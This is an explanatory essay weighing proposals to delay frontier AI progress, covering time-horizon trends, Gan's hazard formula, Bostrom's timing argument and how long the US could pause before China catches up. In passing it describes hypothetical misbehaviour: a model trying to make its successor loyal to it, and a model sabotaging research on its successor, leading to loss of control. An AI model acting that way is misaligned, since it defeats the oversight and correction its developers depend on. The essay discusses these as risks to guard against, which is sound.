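# Buying time against rapid AI progress: the measures proposed, what each would achieve, and whether they are justified

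## What buying time means

In debates about artificial intelligence, buying time means delaying the date at which AI systems reach some level of ability, so that people have longer to prepare. Safety researchers would use the time to work out how to make a very capable system do what its developers intend. Governments would write rules and find staff who can enforce them, and security engineers would repair software before an attacker's AI finds the holes. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it, or if it applies to the wrong systems. The relevant target is frontier AI, which means the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work.

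### How a company makes and runs a model

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs a program that feeds the model enormous quantities of text. Whenever the model predicts the next fragment of text badly, the program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model can write prose and code. In a second stage, the developer sets the model tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. Both stages are part of training, which occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then loads the finished weights onto other machines and runs the model to answer questions or carry out jobs, which is called inference.

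Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. A rival can also gain some of a stronger model's capabilities without stealing anything, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Both limit how much one developer's restraint can slow the others.

Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A company divides its compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research includes both the big training runs and the many smaller experiments that show what to put into them. Safety research includes making models do what is intended, testing them, and monitoring them in use. Much the same hardware can do all three jobs, so using it for one leaves less for the others. Many proposals for slowing down focus on compute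 for this reason, and because outsiders can count chips but not ideas.

These three categories overlap. Research on getting a model to follow instructions is safety research, but it also improves the product. Companies also now run their own models at scale to do research, which is inference used for capability research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' compute bills for coding agents run as high as $23,000 a day.

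### How fast the models are improving

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

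*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

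Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. If the faster trend held, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would be regulating models with a horizon a hundred times longer than when it started. At that rate, a six-month stop would forgo about a threefold increase.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

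A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR concedes that they are cleaner than most jobs, and that its human times describe somebody new to the project rather than an experienced employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on work inside their own companies. Extrapolating METR's measure to the best models of September 2026, at an 80% success rate, gave a task length of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about twelve minutes. The comparison is harsh, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which was reconstructed from a separate index of benchmark scores, but a gap that large is still hard to dismiss. The performance of OpenAI's agents also varies widely across kinds of work. According to Udinmwen, they finish 46% of two-to-four-hour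 research tasks without help and manage 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems.

The 3.6-month figure is good evidence that models are improving very quickly at well-defined tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how much of a researcher's job they can take over, which matters more for the argument about buying time.

### Why the pace could quicken

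For most of the field's history, people made every improvement to AI. In automated AI research, AI systems do the research that produces their successors, so each advance can speed up the next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three links: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. If each link is strong enough, each cycle takes less time than the last, even with no new chips.

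The middle link is the doubtful one, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. If a company multiplied its research staff by ten but kept the same chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting to run experiments. Davidson thinks recent experience rules out the strongest form of this objection, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a compute limit. But he also thinks compute could limit progress later, and calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

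The doubling he relies on comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's investigators access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

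OpenAI describes itself in similar terms. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

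People worry most about the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work. Nobody knows how long it would last. It could take years if compute is the bottleneck, or far less time if Davidson's three links all hold. Courts, parliaments and standards bodies would still work at their usual speed. A three-month safety test is a modest delay when models change once a year, but if they change every few weeks, the tested model would be out of date before the test finished.

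### Pause, pacing, moratorium, ban

People who want to slow AI progress want different things. In a pause, developers temporarily stop making frontier models more capable. Customers keep the models they have, and safety research can continue.

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capability rises, without necessarily stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast".

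A moratorium is a legal ban, so it does not depend on voluntary restraint. It lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met, whereas a permanent ban has no end date or condition for ending. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a moratorium that ends only when developers prove their systems safe will never end if nobody can do so.

The choice between stopping and pacing affects how much time a measure buys. Suppose companies stop training for a year but keep buying chips and writing down ideas. They build up an overhang, an unused stock that lets them jump ahead when the pause ends, so the pause buys less than a year. Pacing allows less of an overhang to build up. But it requires a measure of capability that everyone accepts, and checking whether a company is going too fast is harder than checking whether it has stopped.

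Not every actor can do all of these things. Members of the public can protest, vote, oppose a data centre in their town or refuse to work for a developer, but they mostly have to act through somebody else. Legislatures can impose a moratorium and punish those who break it, but they rarely act quickly. The companies control the compute, so they could stop immediately, but one that stopped alone would give up its lead (the number of months by which its followers trail it) and probably some customers. A government's executive branch can usually move faster than its legislature, through export controls, purchasing and emergency powers, and at the extreme by taking control of a company. Only states acting together can bind developers in every country that has them, and they would first need to reach an agreement and then find a way to check that it was being followed.

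### Where the idea came from

The phrase "buying time" caught on among AI safety researchers in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) should work on delay instead. They guessed that about 20% already did and recommended 40 to 60%.

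They argued mainly that a year's delay gives an extra year to everyone in the field, including the few researchers most likely to solve the problem, so a middling researcher might contribute more by helping to gain that year than by doing research. They also thought that an extra year at the end was worth more than one now. Researchers could by then study nearly finished systems and use AI assistants, which might make their time five to ten times as valuable. Larsen thought the best objection was that slowing the careful companies could let a careless one overtake them.

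*Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), a follow-up by the same three writers, listed private conversations with researchers at the AI companies, demonstrations of models misbehaving, joint events and shared safety standards. These methods were mild compared with later proposals, and almost everything in the paper aimed to persuade people inside the industry.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in a reply beneath the follow-up that about half of the proposals would do harm if many people carried them out badly, and that the best way to pursue the rest was to join a company's safety team. He had some evidence for the first point. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI alignment, and only two had produced one he did not find clearly flawed. He therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread bad arguments, and he disliked a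 plan that relied on a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". Another commenter, habryka, wrote beneath the first post that telling people how powerful AI will become tends to make them want to build it. Shah did expect concern about AI risk to grow as the technology became more visceral to people, and that forecast has held up well.

In December 2022, Grace (2022) took the case beyond company research teams in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. The idea reached the general public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, among them the AI researcher Yoshua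 Bengio and Elon Musk. The companies did not comply, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

By 2026 people inside the companies were making the request. In July, employees wrote in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world may need "the option to buy time". In September, Amodei, who runs one of the companies that had carried on in 2023, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly.

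## Deciding whether a delay lowers the risk

Delaying AI development helps only if somebody learns enough in the meantime to make later models safer, and if that gain outweighs the disadvantages of waiting. During the delay, people go on using existing models, some of which may be dangerous. Anyone who proposes a delay first has to judge whether it would meet both conditions.

### A formula for the danger

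The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the trade-off as a formula. The catastrophe he has in mind is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the formula gives the risk of it per month:

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end.

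The term h(F), which Gan calls "state hazard", is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in the world. The longer people run the model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

Step hazard, the term k(F) × speed of advance, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A company that advances at half the speed halves its step hazard per month but takes twice as many months, so the total for the whole advance stays the same. State hazard, however, builds up every month, so a slow advance is more dangerous than a fast one if safety research achieves nothing.

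S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains once developers apply that knowledge. The fraction is 1 when there is no knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves it. Gan assumes that knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard equally and remains effective for every later model.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks. The overall chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) rather than H itself, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A risk of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a chance of about 11%.

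Gan takes the numbers for his example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the developers stop for a year at the start but continue safety research at the usual rate, S rises by 1.03, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. That reduces the cumulative hazard to roughly 0.50, or a 39% chance of catastrophe. The existing model also carries a small risk of its own, which adds 0.018 over the year of waiting and brings the chance to 40%.

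Gan set up the calculation to reproduce a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict regulation, under which companies must argue from evidence that their systems are safe enough, could cut the risk to around 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a one-year stop and then assumed that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard, the rate that gives 40%. The AI Futures Project had offered its percentages "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain how hard alignment would be. The calculation therefore illustrates a belief about safety research but does not test it. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

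The formula is more useful for seeing how the answer moves when the beliefs change. Repeating the same sum with other inputs gives the following chances of catastrophe after a one-year stop:

| Yield of safety research | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed | 10% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan fitted it | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Half as much | 57% | 16% | 6% |
| A quarter as much | 67% | 20% | 8% |
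| Nothing | 76% | 25% | 10% |

The lower starting points are within the range of published estimates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, treats 75% as the upper end of a range and 25% as a lower case, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. The year's delay lowers the risk by six percentage points at best for somebody who starts at 10%, compared with 35 for somebody who starts at 75%.

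In the bottom row, the year of delay makes matters very slightly worse. A long, steady slowdown would do more harm under the same assumption. Gan considers a rule that leaves only 7.7% of compute for capability research and so lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research yields nothing, that rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

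### What the time is for

Whether a delay lowers the risk therefore depends on what people would do with the extra months. Amodei wants to use them for alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He argues that today's models make all this work far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, each extra month would achieve more now than it would have then, though he doesn't estimate how much more.

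The AI Futures Project gives a more concrete example, in which a company catches its current model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. The company would want to withdraw the model and understand what went wrong before training anything stronger, but in a race it may feel that it doesn't have time. With more time, it could also choose designs that cost more to run but are easier to monitor, such as models whose chains of reasoning people can read.

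Compute also affects the speed of safety learning, but only to a limited extent. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something by studying the models it has already released. If a company stops capability research and gives all its compute to customers, safety learning falls to half its usual speed. If it moves the freed compute to safety research, learning runs at a little more than twice its usual speed. Even giving safety research all the company's chips, 20 times the usual share, would make learning only 2.7 times as fast as usual. These figures are also assumptions, but a field short of good ideas and experienced people would plausibly have trouble using so many more chips at once.

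Governments and companies also need time for work other than research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. Over four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A government might set up one new agency in a similar period. The AI Futures Project would like governments to learn to measure frontier capabilities, vet outside auditors, and settle in advance what access those auditors will have. It also wants companies to improve their security, since a foreign state could probably steal their best models now.

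Grace thinks AI safety researchers have held delay to an unfair standard. By her account, they spent about 15 years on the extremely ambitious project of designing a superhuman AI that would reliably do good before they gave up, yet they dismissed slowing down as hopeless because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She also describes a habit of treating any finite delay as no delay at all, as if a regulation that misses some dangerous projects must be worthless.

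Grace argues that restraint is possible because people have held back other technologies over worries about safety or ethics. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, and countries did not need a treaty to bring that about. Economic incentives can also be weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace argues that an AI system that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else has no economic value to them, so they would build it only by mistake.

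These examples are good evidence that people can hold a technology back, but they do not show that doing so is wise. One of Grace's own cases suggests that it can be harmful. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace claims only that the first guess about slowing AI should be a strong "probably". Her last argument also depends on the makers agreeing that the system is dangerous, and they are often the people least inclined to think so.

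### A month now or a month later

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez valued an extra year late in AI development more than an immediate one, because by then researchers could study nearly finished systems with help from AI assistants. Most later writers on timing agree, though Gan's arithmetic partly contradicts this view.

The AI Futures Project adds that the risk of going too fast is higher late in the takeoff period. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can) exists, then fairly fast for about a year, and then more slowly as researchers use up the easier problems. On those assumptions, the best pause usually comes just before full deployment and lasts from a few months to a few years.

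In Gan's basic scenario, a month's pause lowers the risk more if it comes early. The reduction equals the knowledge gained during the pause, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of the takeoff period, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. By about month 16, a pause raises the hazard, because the current model is dangerous to keep running and little danger lies ahead that new knowledge could help reduce.

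Gan then tests the two assumptions that favour waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for later models, the best time to start is only two months later. Under both assumptions, it is month nine. Even then, a one-year pause starting at month nine leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for one starting immediately. The starting date within the takeoff period matters much less than whether the research works at all.

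That result is not enough to decide whether to slow down today, because Gan starts counting time only when AI can fully automate coding. The better argument for waiting until then is that only a limited amount of delay is available. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, a rival country would catch up in about a year, so a month of delay used now may not be available later. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one.

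If governments wait to impose a delay, they may fail to act in time. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed risk falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. A government that needed three months to agree that the situation had become serious would miss nearly all of that period. Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive pacing should start at about the point of full coding automation, which their individual median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it today, but they all favour trying out moderate limits now so that governments know how to impose stricter ones later. That seems sensible, since practice has little downside and an unprepared government might fail just when a month's delay would reduce the risk most.

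### Overhang and crowding at the front

The 40% example leaves out overhang, because Gan held the stock of compute constant during the year. Companies would probably keep installing chips. If compute doubles every six months, as he assumes elsewhere, a company that stops for a year restarts with four times as much. Research speed in his model rises with the square root of compute, so the company would then move twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the stop. A 12-month stop at the start of the takeoff period would delay its end by only 5.2 months. Bostrom worries that the jump afterwards could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and worries mostly about long international agreements, which could let a lot of it build up.

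One answer is to limit development after the pause as well as during it. After a one-year pause, a company whose compute had kept growing could follow its original development path, a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest could go to customers and safety research. The overhang would then be an advantage, but only if somebody could still enforce a limit after the pause, when the pressure to catch up would be greatest. A pause might also reduce the investment that pays for new chips, which Gan's model does not account for.

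Gan also finds that a delay can help even if safety research learns nothing and compute keeps growing. In that case, a year's stop at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the company afterwards moves through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. He concedes that this holds only if step hazard rises in proportion to speed. That assumption excludes the objection of people who worry about overhang, who think a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same distance covered gradually.

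A stop can also increase the number of companies at the front. If only the leaders stop, their followers catch up, and several companies can then make the next dangerous move. None of them has enough of a lead to take much extra care, and any agreement needs more signatures. If a year's delay cut the cumulative hazard to 0.51 but also doubled the number of companies at the front, and each added the same risk, the total would return to 1.02, or a 64% chance, erasing most of the gain.

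The worry about crowding, that a delay lets more companies catch up to the front, is probably too gloomy. Companies that use similar methods share many of the same flaws and can share the fixes. Followers also distil the leaders' models and borrow their discoveries, so they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. A rule that binds every company near the front removes part of the problem, though companies further back would still catch up to the limit. Crowding is therefore a strong objection to one careful company stopping alone, but a weaker objection to a rule for the whole industry.

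### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom's paper also contains the most careful argument that delay causes deaths. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that such a system might cure. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and success would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

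That figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the threshold at 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and few people who want a delay want it to be permanent.

Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In it, waiting lowers the risk at launch, but more people die of ordinary causes first. He solves for the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. If the risk starts at 75% and falls by 64% a year (Gan's fitted yield), Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. If it starts at 10%, the wait is 1.4 years. If safety research removes only 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives 13 years for a starting risk of 75% and no wait for a starting risk of 10%. So even a calculation that counts the harms of delay often supports a longer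 pause than most governments are considering.

The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate close to the real one, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about four years instead of not waiting at all.

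The calculation counts only people who are alive now, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a very long delay can be worthwhile for somebody who counts future people, if it makes survival more likely. Among people alive now, those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch. Personal stakes do not settle the matter, though. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström gives his age as 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

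The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more. That difference is a reason not to leave the timing to a handful of executives. Bostrom says his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not support any particular policy. When a commenter on the LessWrong version predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, he answered that he was examining one component of a wider moral view. That component carries real weight, because a year's delay that makes AI no safer could result in millions of deaths, which supporters of a pause rarely mention.

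### If society changes slowly anyway

Some researchers doubt that the speed of frontier development is the right concern. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that how fast people and organisations change determines the pace of AI's effects, and that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the neglected defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave evidence in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that change is slow. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations often still use simple statistical methods decades after researchers invented better ones. Caution is a major reason, and it is often justified. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. If most of the harm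 from AI would come through its use in hospitals, banks and government offices, their caution already slows that harm, and slowing frontier development would add little protection.

The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI will spread quickly and that progress has no strict speed limits. Hospitals' slow adoption of software is certainly a poor guide to the AI companies themselves, which already let models write most of their code. Loss of control could begin inside one of these companies, with a model that sabotages the research on its successor, even if no hospital had adopted AI. Slow adoption therefore protects much better against job losses than against loss of control.

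Resilience is worth having on either view. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research and propose measures a government could adopt without first deciding whether to slow frontier AI development. But patching software, preparing hospitals for an engineered disease and training regulators all take months or years. If capabilities improve faster than this work can proceed, the need for time to build resilience is another reason to want a delay.

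## How long one country can slow down alone

The most common objection to any domestic slowdown is that Chinese companies would carry on and overtake American ones, so the most dangerous systems would appear in a country where American rules don't apply. The objection is sound in the long run, because a leader that stands still eventually loses its place. But policymakers need to know how many months that would take, and they can't work that out from the size of today's lead alone.

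### Why a six-month lead could last a year

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and there would be nothing new to copy.

Gan expresses this as an equation with two parts:

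follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × remaining gap

The symbol δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, through distillation, published methods or anything else that leaks out. Copying therefore slows to nothing as the gap closes.

Suppose the follower is keeping pace six months and 100 points behind the leader, so it gains 16.7 points a month. If 80% of that comes from copying, its own research supplies only 3.3 points a month. After the leader stops, the follower covers 69 points in the first six months. By then it is gaining 7.5 points a month, and the last 31 points take another six months.

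Gan's full version also lets the follower's own research speed up as its models and chips improve. Gan took the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower six months behind would catch a halted leader in 12 months, and worked out how much copying that would require. The follower would have to close 10.6% of the gap each month by copying, which would account for 81% of its initial progress. Because Gan started from the project's estimate, these results don't independently confirm it.

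How long the leader can slow down depends heavily on how much the follower can do by itself. With as much compute as the leader and no copying, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. This is shorter than the six-month lead because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Gan's main example assumes a much weaker follower, whose own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. His intermediate cases imply that a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about eight months. National totals are a crude guide to what the leading companies have, but they suggest a year may be optimistic.

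### Three months behind, or seven

Nobody can measure the lead directly, because companies don't publish results for models they are still developing. Researchers instead compare models that the public can use. Most of these studies compare closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anybody can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

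*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model had first matched its score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

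Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference is timing. Epoch AI published its cyber figure on 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro became available (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The skill tested also matters. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

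The result also depends on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than the public one, and the internal models are the ones that would do automated research. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is a judgement about overall capability and is compatible with most of the measurements. Raschka's estimate of three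 months is below that range, but it depends heavily on one very recent release.

### How much of the catching up is copying

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by buying access through grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" and switching automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

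The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and say that it greatly shortens the work and makes it cheaper. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so they could only have contributed to later updates. Even proof that a company distilled a model wouldn't show how many months it saved.

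Moonshot disputes the agencies' view of its work. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026), reports the company's position that K3 improved mainly because of its own architecture, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another). The commentary presents K3.1 Pro as the best counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. It also reports that Chinese developers released little of note for two months after the defences tightened, which many people took as confirmation of the claim.

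Raschka's figures give Moonshot some support. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If distillation explained nearly all Chinese progress, the lag should have grown as defences against it improved. But these are only two models, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on data it had collected before the improvements. Distillation probably explains a large part of Chinese progress, but the evidence doesn't establish a figure as precise as Gan's 81%.

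The dispute has an odd consequence for the argument about slowing down. People who think China mostly copies often oppose a slowdown, yet if they are right, the United States could stop for longer, because the copying would dry up. If Moonshot is right, Chinese companies could carry on without American help and a halt would have to be short. Gan's simpler formula, which holds the follower's own research constant, gives these catch-up times in months:

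| Lead when the leader stops | No copying | 40% from copying | 60% from copying | 80% from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

Six months would be a cautious delay to plan around, but even that assumes that the true lead is longer than Raschka's figure or that copying matters a lot. The United States could lengthen the delay by making copying harder or by restricting the follower's chips. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. A pause alone wouldn't stop distillation, because the companies would still sell access to their existing models.

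### Slower at home, riskier for the world

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could from the same position through its own research alone. At full speed the leader puts half its compute into capability research, but against the weak follower in his main example, 0.86% would be enough to stay ahead indefinitely. Against a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute, the same formula gives a minimum of about 7%. A leader that used only the minimum would see its lead shrink almost to nothing and have no time to react if the follower did better than expected.

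A country that stays ahead can still be in danger, because a follower's models can escape human control too. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. He then compares domestic rules, assuming that the follower races throughout.

Two of them backfire. The first is a monthly risk ceiling, which makes the leader slow down whenever its estimated danger reaches a limit. The second is a model lag, which lets companies use only older models for AI research. Considered without a rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower, both raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world:

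| Rule for the leader | Worldwide risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower | Worldwide risk if the follower also has to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
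| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag slow progress most late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous. That gives the follower time to catch up, so two very dangerous programmes run for months instead of one. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly, and the pause comes at the start, while the follower's models are still fairly weak. This reason for slowing down earlier conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down most near the end, which makes more sense when every country near the front does the same.

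The first column of risks relies on the very strong assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger in both countries, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's programme. If the follower instead has to get through its own takeoff period, the ceiling and the lag no longer raise the total risk, but the pause lowers it only from 99% to 94%. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a pause falls to 47%. A country that slows down alone therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns about safety, even with a rival.

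### Restarting, and whether China would race

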